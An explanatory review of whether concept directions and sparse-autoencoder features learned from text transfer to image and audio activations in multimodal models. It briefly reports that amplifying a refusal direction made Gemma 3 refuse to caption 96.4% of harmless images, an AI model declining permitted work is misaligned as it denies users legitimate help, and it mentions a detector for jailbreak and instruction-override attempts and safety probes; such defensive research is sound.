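# Do concepts learned from text carry over to images and sound in multimodal models?

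## How images and sound enter a language model, and how concepts are read from it

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes images or sound as well as text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have built most of their tools from text alone, but some of those tools also respond to images or sound. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic used only text to build a dictionary of about 34 million entries for the internal activity of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. They reported that one entry was active wherever a passage mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and also on pictures of the bridge.

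A picture contains no words and reaches the model by a different route from text. How to interpret a response to a picture depends on that route and on how the researchers obtained the entry that responds, both of which differ between experiments.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, which is a vector of up to several thousand numbers. It first replaces each token in the text with its embedding. From then on it computes only on vectors, one for each position in the sequence, so any vector of the right length can fill a position, even if it did not come from text.

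The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take up something from "river" a few words earlier. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in a form that amounts to

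x′ = x + A(x)

x″ = x′ + F(x′)

where x is the vector entering the layer, A the attention block, F the feed-forward block and x″ the vector leaving. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a channel between layers: each block takes its input from the stream by a linear map and adds its output back by another, and what one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The activations in the experiments that follow are mostly residual stream vectors at one layer and one position.

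Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the activation at a word can hold content from a picture earlier in the prompt. To learn how a model represents the picture, an experimenter has to take activations at the picture's positions. A direction that responds at the last word of the question may be detecting content that earlier layers have already moved there from the picture's positions.

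### Turning pictures and sounds into vectors

For a picture, a vision encoder (a separate network, usually trained beforehand) divides the image into a grid of square patches and computes a vector for each. These vectors have the encoder's own length and layout, so an adapter converts them to the length the language model uses. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give the arrangement in one line. The encoder E maps an image x to patch vectors V = E(x), the adapter P maps each of them separately to give Z = P(V), and the language model f receives the result together with the embedded question q, so that the probability of an answer a is

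p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)])

The language model processes Z exactly as it would a sequence of word embeddings. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a small model for study that turns each picture into 256 vectors and places them right after the start-of-sequence marker. These vectors need not match the embedding of any word, because the adapter can put them anywhere in the space and is trained only to make the model's answers correct.

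Sound goes through one more step. *Towards Audio Token Compression in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) describes this for the audio model Qwen2-Audio. Software resamples the recording to 16,000 values per second and computes a spectrogram, which gives the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. The window advances 10 milliseconds at a time, giving about 100 frames per second. The encoder and a pooling step reduce these to about one vector per 40 milliseconds. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) presents a speech model whose adapter reduces the rate to one vector per 80 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech, perhaps 25 words, fill 125 positions. A concept that takes one or two tokens in writing can spread over many positions in a recording or a picture, and an experimenter has to choose whether to average over them, take the highest value or pick one.

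Some models use discrete codes instead. A tokenizer replaces each image patch or slice of sound with an entry from a learned codebook, so a picture becomes a list of code numbers, much like text. Because this discards detail, *UALM* (2025) uses continuous vectors for input sound. To produce sound, it predicts eight codes per frame, at 50 frames per second.

### Four designs, and what each can show

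How much a model's response to a picture reveals about its language model depends on which weights the developers changed when they added image input. In the simplest design, they freeze the language model and train only the adapter. Venhoff and colleagues used this design to connect Google's Gemma-2-2B to CLIP's image encoder, with a single linear map as the adapter. Lee and colleagues showed that the approach also works at a far larger scale by training a 50-million-parameter adapter between a frozen encoder and GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. The combined model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects, compared with 42.3% without the images.

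A frozen language model keeps the weights that text training produced, so a dictionary or probe made for the text model still fits. Venhoff and colleagues chose a frozen model for this reason. If a direction found for a concept using only text then distinguishes pictures that contain the concept from pictures that do not, image training cannot have created that direction inside the language model. The adapter must be mapping pictures onto an arrangement the model had already learned from text.

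For most current vision-language models, developers instead take a text model and continue training it, together with the vision components, on images paired with text. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) examines LLaVA-NeXT, which was built from the text model Vicuna 7B, a CLIP encoder and a two-layer adapter. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies PaliGemma2, which started from Gemma 2, and Idefics3, which started from Llama 3.1.

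After fine-tuning, a text-only direction can come from either the original text model or the fine-tuned one. Gan and colleagues use the original. If one of their directions fails on images, the cause may be the change in weights rather than the change from text to images. Testing the same direction on text in the fine-tuned model would help to tell these explanations apart. Success is also harder to interpret than in a frozen model, because training on captioned images may itself have moved image activations towards the directions for the matching words.

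Published labels don't reliably show which of a model's weights were changed in training. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts models by how early they combine modalities, lists LLaVA among those with a frozen language model. But the comparison table in Venhoff and colleagues' paper records that LLaVA's developers fine-tuned its language model.

A unified model generates text and images with the same weights. *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Chinese research institute BAAI, describes one such network, with 34.1 billion parameters and a single vocabulary of 282,926 tokens, 151,854 for text and 131,072 for pieces of images. Its developers trained it to predict the next token, text or image, on a corpus drawn mostly from video frames and transcripts. Other systems called unified share less. *UniMore* (2026) lists Transfusion, which predicts text token by token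 but produces images by diffusion (removing noise in steps), and Janus-Pro, which encodes images one way for understanding and another way for generation, so a direction that works on pictures in the prompt could well fail on pictures the model generates.

When a model can output images, an experimenter can alter a direction derived only from text during image generation and check whether the picture changes, a test the other designs don't allow. However, text and images can pass through the same weights and still produce different activations. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) finds that text and images occupy separate narrow regions inside such models, a separation known as the modality gap.

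CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a dual encoder, with one network for images and another for text. Training pushes their output vectors together when a caption belongs to a picture and apart when it does not. The two networks share only this output space, which is used to compute a similarity score. A direction from the text encoder's inner layers therefore has no meaning in the image encoder. CLIP also has no decoder, so it generates no text or images that an intervention could change. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies the image encoder alone by training dictionaries on its activations, but because those dictionaries come from images, they leave open whether anything learned from text carries over. CLIP matters for that question mainly because its image encoder feeds both LLaVA-NeXT and the frozen model of Venhoff and colleagues.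 That encoder was trained with captions, so the vectors that reach the adapter already reflect language to some extent.

### Getting a direction from text

A direction is a vector v in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. To measure how strongly an activation h expresses the concept, they project h onto it:

s = h · v / ‖v‖

The simplest way to obtain v is to subtract averages. One collects activations from text with the concept and from text without it, and computes the difference of means:

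v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Gan and colleagues do this for concepts such as counting and spatial position, using a small set of sentences that each contain one anchor word expressing the concept. They average the activations at the anchor words and subtract the average over other words in the same sentences, which largely cancels out topic and style. The resulting difference can reflect more than the concept, since number words, for instance, also differ from the words around them in grammar.

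A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations. It computes

p(concept | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the offset b so that the correct labels become likely. The direction is w. It usually differs from the difference of means, because training favours dimensions in which the two classes are reliably apart and discounts those in which both vary widely. That pattern of variation comes from text, and images may vary along other dimensions. The offset comes from text too, so a probe can rank pictures in the right order and still place all of them on the same side of its threshold.

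Probes also overfit small datasets easily. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a plane can nearly always split a few dozen points, however they are labeled. Gan and colleagues therefore first compress the activations to half as many dimensions as they have example sentences. A probe that does well on new data shows that the information is present, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, high accuracy does not imply that the model uses it.

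Both methods need labels and a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a two-layer network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder of Templeton and colleagues gives feature i the strength

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the activation and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves most features off. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

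x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average, over a great many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum after it is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the network could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

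Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore unexplained, and a concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model. Each feature also has two vectors, eᵢ and dᵢ, which need not point in the same direction. Whether the feature responds to a photograph depends on eᵢ and the offset bᵢ, while an intervention on the model uses dᵢ.

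A direction for "bridge" found in one model is of little use in an unrelated one, however researchers obtained it and even when both models handle only text. Lee and colleagues fitted the best linear map, with an offset, from the token embeddings of the Kimi model family to those of Qwen3. On held-out tokens, the error was still 0.77 to 0.89 times the embeddings' squared length.

### Steering, and the assumption behind all these methods

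Projection only measures. To intervene, an experimenter adds the direction to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. If the output changes as expected for the concept, the direction affects what the model does, which probe accuracy alone cannot show. Templeton and colleagues use a variant called clamping, which holds a feature at a fixed strength throughout. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model's replies described the model itself as the bridge. Strong steering can also make the output incoherent, so Rajaram and colleagues score each steered answer for both coherence and movement towards the intended concept.

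When the prompt includes a picture, the experimenter must also decide where to add the vector. Gan and colleagues try adding it at the image positions, the text positions, and both. These are different tests because a vector added only at the words of the question can improve the answer without changing how the model represents the picture.

All these methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If a concept has no such direction, a difference of means or a probe will still return a vector, but it will not represent the concept.

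*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of the strong form "almost certainly false" for these models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some human-interpretable features over a useful range. The survey notes that showing one feature is linear does not justify the same claim about another, so each concept needs its own evidence. A direction that works for sentiment, for example, is not evidence that one will work for deceit.

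## What it means for a text direction to respond to an image

A direction built from text gives a number for any activation of the right length, including one at an image position. Researchers who report that such a direction responds to images may mean that the number is high, that it is higher when the image contains the concept, or that changing it alters the model's output. An experiment can show one of these without the others.

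### Grades of transfer

The reading of an input x is the projection r(x) = h(x) · d, where h(x) is the activation of x and d is a text-only direction of length 1.

Activation transfer means that r(x) is high for images that contain the concept, judged against a level taken from text, such as the usual value of r(x) on sentences that mention the concept. A researcher can establish this without testing any images that lack the concept.

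Discriminative transfer means r(x) separates images with the concept from images without it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept has a higher reading than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

Causal transfer means that changing the activation along d at the image positions changes the output as expected for that concept. If d stands for "red" and the picture shows a blue car, adding d at the car's positions should make the model more likely to call the car red. In a model that generates pictures, adding d while it generates a car should make the car redder.

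Using a probe as an alarm also requires threshold transfer. One chooses a threshold τ on text so that r(x) > τ indicates the concept with known rates of false alarms and misses. The threshold transfers if the error rates on images are about the same. AUROC can't show this, because it depends only on the order of the readings, not their level.

### High readings that don't discriminate

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested a direction for refusal, a model's tendency to decline a request. They computed it by subtracting the average activation for harmless text requests that the model answered from the average for harmful ones that it refused. Then they projected the activations for safe and unsafe images onto this direction. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, both groups of images projected strongly onto it. The separation score, the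 mean cosine of unsafe images with the direction minus the mean cosine of safe ones, was close to zero in this model and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. A strong projection from unsafe images is therefore not enough to show that a model recognises danger in pictures.

The lack of separation also affected Gemma 3's behaviour. When D'Incà and colleagues amplified the component each activation already had along the direction at layer 10, the model refused to caption 96.4% of the safe images.

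Vector length can also produce high readings, because a projection is the length of the activation times its cosine with d. *LatentLens* (2026) finds, across nine combinations of language model and image encoder, that the vectors at image positions are longer than those at text positions, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In an invented example, a text activation of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 gives a reading of 5. An image activation of length 1,000 gives a reading of 10 with a cosine of only 0.01, which is no more than a random direction would be expected to give in a space of several thousand dimensions.

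Unlike the projection, the cosine doesn't depend on an activation's length, but it is still affected by any component that all activations share. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports that in the middle layers of the unified model UniAR, two random activations have a cosine of about 0.75 when they come from the same modality, and 0.65 when one comes from text and the other from an image. A cosine of 0.65 between a picture and a sentence in those layers is therefore no evidence that they share content.

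### Discrimination without an effect on the output

A direction can separate images perfectly at a place where the model no longer uses the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this in a small image network they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. They trained linear probes to read the total count from the activation of one image patch. They also copied activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another, a method called activation patching, and checked whether the predicted count changed.

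In the final layers, probes on patches that contained a shape recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but when Huang and Chang copied the activation of one shape from a two-shape image into the matching position of a one-shape image, the prediction rose from one to two. The network has no language component, so the result concerns the general relation between what probes can read and what a network uses, not text directions in particular.

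*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a similar mismatch in three vision-language models across twelve benchmarks. Visual evidence for the correct answer was readable from intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers. Exchanging activations between runs shifted the answer only when the activations came from late layers. A text-only direction that separates images well at a middle layer could therefore fail as a steering vector at that layer.

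In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. An input score measured how well the tokens that activate a feature match the words its direction promotes, and an output score measured how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those words. Few features scored high on both. One feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero, and strong amplification only made the model repeat the word "school". If firing on a word is weak evidence that a feature controls what the model writes, firing on a picture is unlikely to be stronger evidence.

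Another feature in the same sample showed the opposite mismatch, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Adding a direction can change the output even if the model's own activations seldom vary along it in the expected way. Causal transfer therefore doesn't prove discriminative transfer, and researchers have to test for each separately.

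### An offset, an angle and a threshold

A short calculation shows how a direction can rank images perfectly and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose that an image activation is

h = m + s u

where m is the average offset of image activations, u is the unit direction along which the concept varies in images, and s is the concept's strength in this picture. Projecting onto the text direction d gives

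h · d = m · d + s (u · d)

The term m · d is the same for every image. The factor u · d is the cosine of the angle between the concept's direction in images and its direction in text.

Suppose m · d = 3 and u · d = 0.4, so the angle between u and d is about 66 degrees. Let s be 2 for pictures with the concept and 0 for pictures without it. Text scores are also 2 with the concept and 0 without it, so a threshold of 1 separates the two groups of text.

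| Input | Score without the concept | Score with the concept | Flagged at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 2 | Only text with the concept |
| Images, raw | 3 | 3.8 | Every image |
| Images, offset removed | 0 | 0.8 | No image |

The AUROC is 1 in every row. On raw images, the offset lifts all scores above the threshold of 1. Centring the images removes the offset, but the threshold still fails because only 40% of the concept's strength in images lies along d. It would work on centred images if u · d exceeded 0.5, which requires an angle below 60 degrees. On raw images with the present angle, it would work only if m · d were between 0.2 and 1. A threshold of 3.4 on the raw scores, or 0.4 on the centred ones, would separate the pictures perfectly, but nobody could find either value from text alone.

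The ranking is perfect here because only the concept varies. If all scores instead scattered around the values in the table with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, the AUROC would be about 0.92 on text, where the two averages are 2 apart, and about 0.71 on images, where they are 0.8 apart. The angle causes this drop, and moving the threshold can't reverse it. The offset doesn't affect the AUROC.

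This affects how to interpret reports that a feature "fires" on a picture. A sparse autoencoder feature fires when e · x + b is positive or, in a common variant, exceeds a learned threshold. Text-only training fits both the encoder direction e and the offset b to text. A feature with e = d and b = −1 would fire on every picture in the example, whether or not the concept was there. With the image offset removed, it would fire on none, although its encoder direction would still rank the pictures perfectly. A feature can therefore fire without having detected the concept, or fail to fire even though its direction carries information about it. Reporting the values before the cut-off, for images with and without the concept, would be more informative.

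Bad thresholds occur in practice. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (*SALLIE*, 2026) built a detector for attempts to get around a model's safety training or override its instructions. They then applied it to Gemma-4-E2B, a model they had not used to choose the detector's settings. Its F1 score on images (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms) was 0.68. Recalibrating only the threshold raised the score to 0.98. The detector was trained on both text and images, so this is not a case of text-only transfer, but it shows how much of an apparent failure can come from the threshold alone.

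In other cases the ranking breaks down. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained safety probes on one collection of images and tested them on another, using MSSBench and VSCBench in both directions. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on MSSBench gave 55% to 79.5% on VSCBench. Recalibrating on harmless images from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%. But across both directions the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.67, and the recalibrated probes caught on average 6% to 14% of the hazards, compared with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the target collection. They call the first problem, which recalibration fixes, "threshold shift" and the second "ranking collapse". Both can occur between two sets of photographs, so a researcher who moves a probe from text to photographs should test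 for both.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

The most basic control is a set of matched images without the concept. It rules out the direction responding to images in general, or to something that tends to accompany the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* made such pairs by editing. An editing model produced a happier and a sadder version of the same picture of a person, with instructions to keep the pose, clothing and background the same. The researchers inspected every pair and regenerated the edits that had failed, which were under 5% of the total.

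If the two groups aren't matched, they may differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues perfectly separated the safe and unsafe images in MMSafeAware, a public benchmark, using only coarse colour statistics. A chance correlation with such colour differences would raise a text-only direction's AUROC, even though the direction was never fitted to them.

One can also keep the input fixed and change the text concept. A recording of a dog, for example, should match "dog" better than "cat". *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared every sound label with every text label in three audio models. Whether the labels matched explained less than 10% of the variation in cosine similarity between whole activation vectors. Between 88% and 100% came from labels that were similar to everything.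 If only matching pairs had been compared, a high cosine would have looked like evidence of a shared concept.

Comparison with random directions of equal size shows whether any disturbance of that strength would have the same effect. Lin and colleagues shifted selected neurons (single entries in the feed-forward activations) along a text-derived direction, and Qwen2.5-Omni then reported a "happy" speaker for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them without steering. When they instead steered five random sets of the same number of neurons, the highest rate was 45%. Part of the increase therefore did not depend on choosing the right neurons, though most of it did. Random directions also help in interpreting small cosines by showing how large a cosine chance can produce. For text-derived and image-derived steering vectors in UniAR, this is only about ±0.03.

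Matching random directions for length alone is a weak control when researchers remove a direction instead of adding one. Removal takes away the activation's projection onto the direction, and that projection is small for most random directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, therefore matched their random directions for the energy removed as well as for length. They removed a direction that separates text from image activations from the unified model Chameleon-7B while it worked on text-only tasks. Accuracy fell 15.2 percentage points further on spatial tasks than on logical ones. With the energy-matched random directions, the corresponding difference was −1.9 ± 3.6 points, so the amount of energy removed does not by itself explain the extra loss on spatial tasks.

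Removing the average offset rules out a high reading that every image would share, but the result depends on which reference images are averaged. If half of the reference images contain the concept, the average in the example above is m + u instead of m, and the centred scores become −0.4 and 0.4 instead of 0 and 0.8. D'Incà and his co-authors avoid this problem by using randomly coloured images with no content.

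Subtracting the same vector from all activations can't change their order along d, because every projection shifts by the same amount. It can change their cosines with d, because the activations become shorter. A wider gap between average cosines after centring is therefore not enough to show that the ranking improved. Showing that requires the AUROC of the projections.

The claim an experiment supports depends on the position where the activations are read. Activations at image positions can't contain anything from a question that comes after the image. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping prompts of equal length. The activations at the image positions did not change at all when the prompt came after the image, but they changed substantially when the prompt came first.

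On the public benchmarks, the prompt added almost nothing to the prediction of the labels, but swapping or blanking it flipped between 6% and 32% of a fixed probe's decisions at the final token. D'Incà and colleagues also read the model's state at the final token, so their results concern its state just before it answers. When the image comes first, the question cannot affect readings at image positions. Lin and colleagues found that their steering still worked when they applied it only at audio positions.

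If a prompt names the concept, a text direction may respond to the word instead of the image. For example, a direction for bridges will probably respond at the final token of "Is there a bridge in this picture?" whatever the picture shows. Leaving out the obvious words may not be enough to prevent this. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with a harmless and a harmful request, then replaced the photograph with a plain grey canvas. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe still separated the two kinds of request with an AUROC of 0.96, slightly better than with the photograph present. The AUROC was 0.98 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 listed hazard words, because the harmful and harmless requests still differed in phrasing and sentence structure.

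A simple remedy is to ask the same neutral question about every picture. The wording may still raise or lower all the readings, but it can't be why one picture scores higher than another. Some concepts depend on picture and wording together, as when a request to serve a dish is harmful only if the photograph shows spoiled food. To test such concepts, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built groups of four combinations, pairing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act. Only one combination in each group is unsafe, and no rule based on the picture or the wording alone can rank it first in more than half of the groups. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B ranked it first in 95.8% of them. Joining the activations from separate runs on the picture and the text gave 93.0%, so the probe's result is little evidence that the model itself combines the two.

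### How striking examples mislead

Reports of transfer often include a set of pictures on which a feature is highly active. Such a set can look persuasive even when the direction means nothing in particular. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this with sentences. For single neurons and for random directions in the language model BERT, they collected the ten sentences with the highest readings and asked two annotators whether each set had a common pattern. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples were small, at 25, 33 and 29 sets respectively, but they provide no evidence that the neurons were more meaningful than the random directions.

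The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. Among questions from Quora, one neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia they were about dated historical events, and among sentences from novels they fit neither description. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how the activations are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a different group lies farthest along the direction in each. Pictures occupy their own region in many multimodal models, and similar pictures may well lie close together there. The top pictures for a text direction could then share a theme even if the direction had no connection to that theme in text.

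Templeton and colleagues state that they chose their image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Such examples can show that a feature is active on some pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not how often it is active on other pictures. If a feature fired on 90% of bridge pictures and 5% of all others, then in a collection of 100,000 pictures with 100 bridges, it would fire on 90 bridge pictures and 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the pictures that activated it would show a bridge. Yet a hand-picked page of bridge photographs would look the same for this feature as for one that fired only on bridges.

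The remedy is to choose the test images before looking at the readings and report the results for all of them. The set should include ordinary pictures drawn at random as well as near misses, such as other suspension bridges. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several datasets, since a pattern found in one may not appear in another. Images with mid-range readings are also useful, because a feature can look specific at its highest values but respond to many other things at moderate ones.

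## Text-trained features tested on images

Text-trained dictionaries are convenient for testing transfer because researchers have already labelled their thousands or millions of features from text. Running one on image positions shows which of those features a picture activates. The experiments so far differ in how researchers chose the pictures, what they measured and whether the language model had been trained on images. Their results also differ on the layer at which the model's representations of pictures begin to resemble those of text.

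### The Claude 3 Sonnet features

Templeton and colleagues also trained two smaller dictionaries, with about 1 million and 4 million features, on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet as the 34-million-feature dictionary. The training text resembled part of the model's pretraining data and included no chat transcripts. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million active ones.

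*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows pictures for four features, which represent the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Two other features, chosen for their relevance to safety, gave more surprising results. A feature for insecure code was active on pictures of people getting past security measures. A feature for software backdoors was active on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery concealing a USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which record what someone types.

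Templeton and colleagues measured how specific the first four features were on text. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 to 3 for how well the highlighted text fitted the feature's description. Text with strong activations fitted well, and text with weak ones fitted less well. They report no such ratings for images, only the hand-picked examples, and they had a tool for finding images that strongly activated a given feature. The images therefore show only activation transfer for the six features.

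Templeton and colleagues provide better evidence in their account of how they searched for features. They ranked the features activated by a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The raw ranking was of little use because some features were strongly active on many images regardless of content, as one would expect if all image activations shared an offset. After they removed all features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first. It was followed by two features for San Francisco, covering its sights and its phone numbers, and then one for landmarks and nature trails.

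This search started with a picture and then looked for a matching feature. The right feature is unlikely to top a list of millions by chance, so this is some evidence of discriminative transfer, but it comes from one picture and one comparison picture.

The steering demonstrations all used text prompts, so they don't show that changing a feature at image positions alters how the model describes an image. Claude 3 Sonnet had also been trained to process images before Templeton and colleagues collected its activations, so the result can't show whether text training alone would have produced directions that also represent concepts in images. In the version of the paper they put on arXiv in May 2026, they call image activations "*dramatically* off-distribution" for the dictionary and treat the transfer as a very preliminary cause for optimism.

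Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for a similar overlap in the open model LLaVA 1.5. They trained their dictionary while the model captioned photographs, so its features are not text-only. For example, they asked the model "What is a clock?" without a picture, then showed it a picture of a clock and asked for a description. For nearly all the classes they examined, the most active 1% of features in the two cases overlapped. However, they took the activations for the picture from the model's written response. If both answers contain the word "clock", the word alone could explain the overlap.

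### Measurements on a frozen language model

Venhoff and colleagues took measurements on thousands of images instead of relying on chosen examples. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen, instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with a linear adapter, which they trained first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions with answers. The combined model recognizes objects reasonably well. On POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture, it answered 72.6% of questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for the first LLaVA and 87% for LLaVA 1.5.

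They then applied Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of text-trained dictionaries, at every layer. On 5,000 examples, they measured both the reconstruction error, averaged over the image positions, and the fraction of the dictionary's features active at an average position. That fraction should be small if image activations resemble text activations.

Venhoff and colleagues' remaining measure was a match rate on 1,000 examples. They took the three features most active anywhere in each picture, and GPT-4o judged whether any of the features' descriptions strongly matched something in it. They had already discarded features active on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text the descriptions came from. This removes features like those that Templeton and colleagues found active on pictures in general.

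As a baseline, they turned each example into text. The prompt gave the answer to the question about the picture as information to consider, followed by the question. This version shows what the measures look like when the relevant visual content arrives as text.

All three measures converged at about layer 18 of 26. From that layer on, the dictionary could rebuild image activations from a few features, and the most active ones often matched the picture's content. Since Gemma was frozen, those features' directions existed before the model received any image.

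The reconstruction error and the fraction of active features don't measure whether features respond to the right concepts. Both would look just as good if every picture of a dog activated features for cars. They also depend on the length of the activations. If one activation is ten times as long as another and the dictionary misses the same proportion of each, the squared error is 100 times as large. More features can also turn on. A feature with e · x = 0.3 and b = −1 is off, but if x becomes ten times as long without changing direction, e · x becomes 3 and the feature turns on. Since image activations are often far longer than text activations, part of the gap in early layers could come from this difference in length.

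The match rate does concern concepts, but it isn't compared with a rate for mismatched pictures, which would show how often GPT-4o accepts the same three descriptions for a random image. The 5% filter limits such chance matches but doesn't eliminate them, because a vague description can fit far more pictures than the feature responds to.

Gemma Scope's dictionaries are also slightly mismatched to this model because they come from the base version of Gemma-2-2B, not the instruction-tuned one. The text baseline has the same mismatch, so this is unlikely to be the main reason images and text differ in the early layers.

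### Training the adapter to fit the dictionary

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the reconstruction error into a training goal. Their method, VISTA, also keeps the image encoder and the language model frozen. It trains a linear adapter to minimise

L = L_CE + (1/|M|) Σₗ ‖SAEₗ(vₗ) − vₗ‖²

where L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the words of the answer, vₗ is an image activation at layer l, SAEₗ(vₗ) is its reconstruction by the text-trained dictionary for that layer, and the sum runs over a set M of layers. In the main experiments M is the first five layers. The added term penalises the adapter whenever the text dictionary can't rebuild the image activations.

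With this term, image activations had about the same reconstruction error and number of active features as text from the first layer on, which is unsurprising because the loss directly trains for this. The match rate is more informative because the added term does not specify which concept a picture contains. With DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the match rate rose about threefold on average across layers. Kravets and colleagues report a rate of 0.63 on images like those in training and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings and other pictures unlike the training photographs.

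Without the added term, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues found. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such alignment. Its image activations stayed dense and hard to reconstruct through all the layers, and the match rate stayed low. The Llama experiment also used a different collection of dictionaries, Llama Scope, so the difference may not be due entirely to the language model.

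The Llama model, with DINOv2 and no added term, still answered 41.0% of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about images. Gemma-2-2B answered 43.5% correctly under the same conditions. So a language model can answer questions about a picture even if its text dictionary reconstructs the image activations poorly at every layer, and if no dictionary feature activates for something in a picture, that is weak evidence that the model missed it.

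Adding the term raised Llama's score to 51.6% and lowered Gemma-2-2B's to 42.1%. VISTA shows that an adapter can convert pictures into a form that a text dictionary can interpret, with little or no loss of performance. It does not show that ordinary adapters do this, which matters because someone auditing a finished model has to work with the adapter it came with.

Kravets and colleagues also checked whether features respond to the right part of an image. They used 380 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around objects. Of the three most active features in each photograph, they kept those whose descriptions named an object in it, then checked whether each feature peaked inside that object's box. The table gives the proportion that did.

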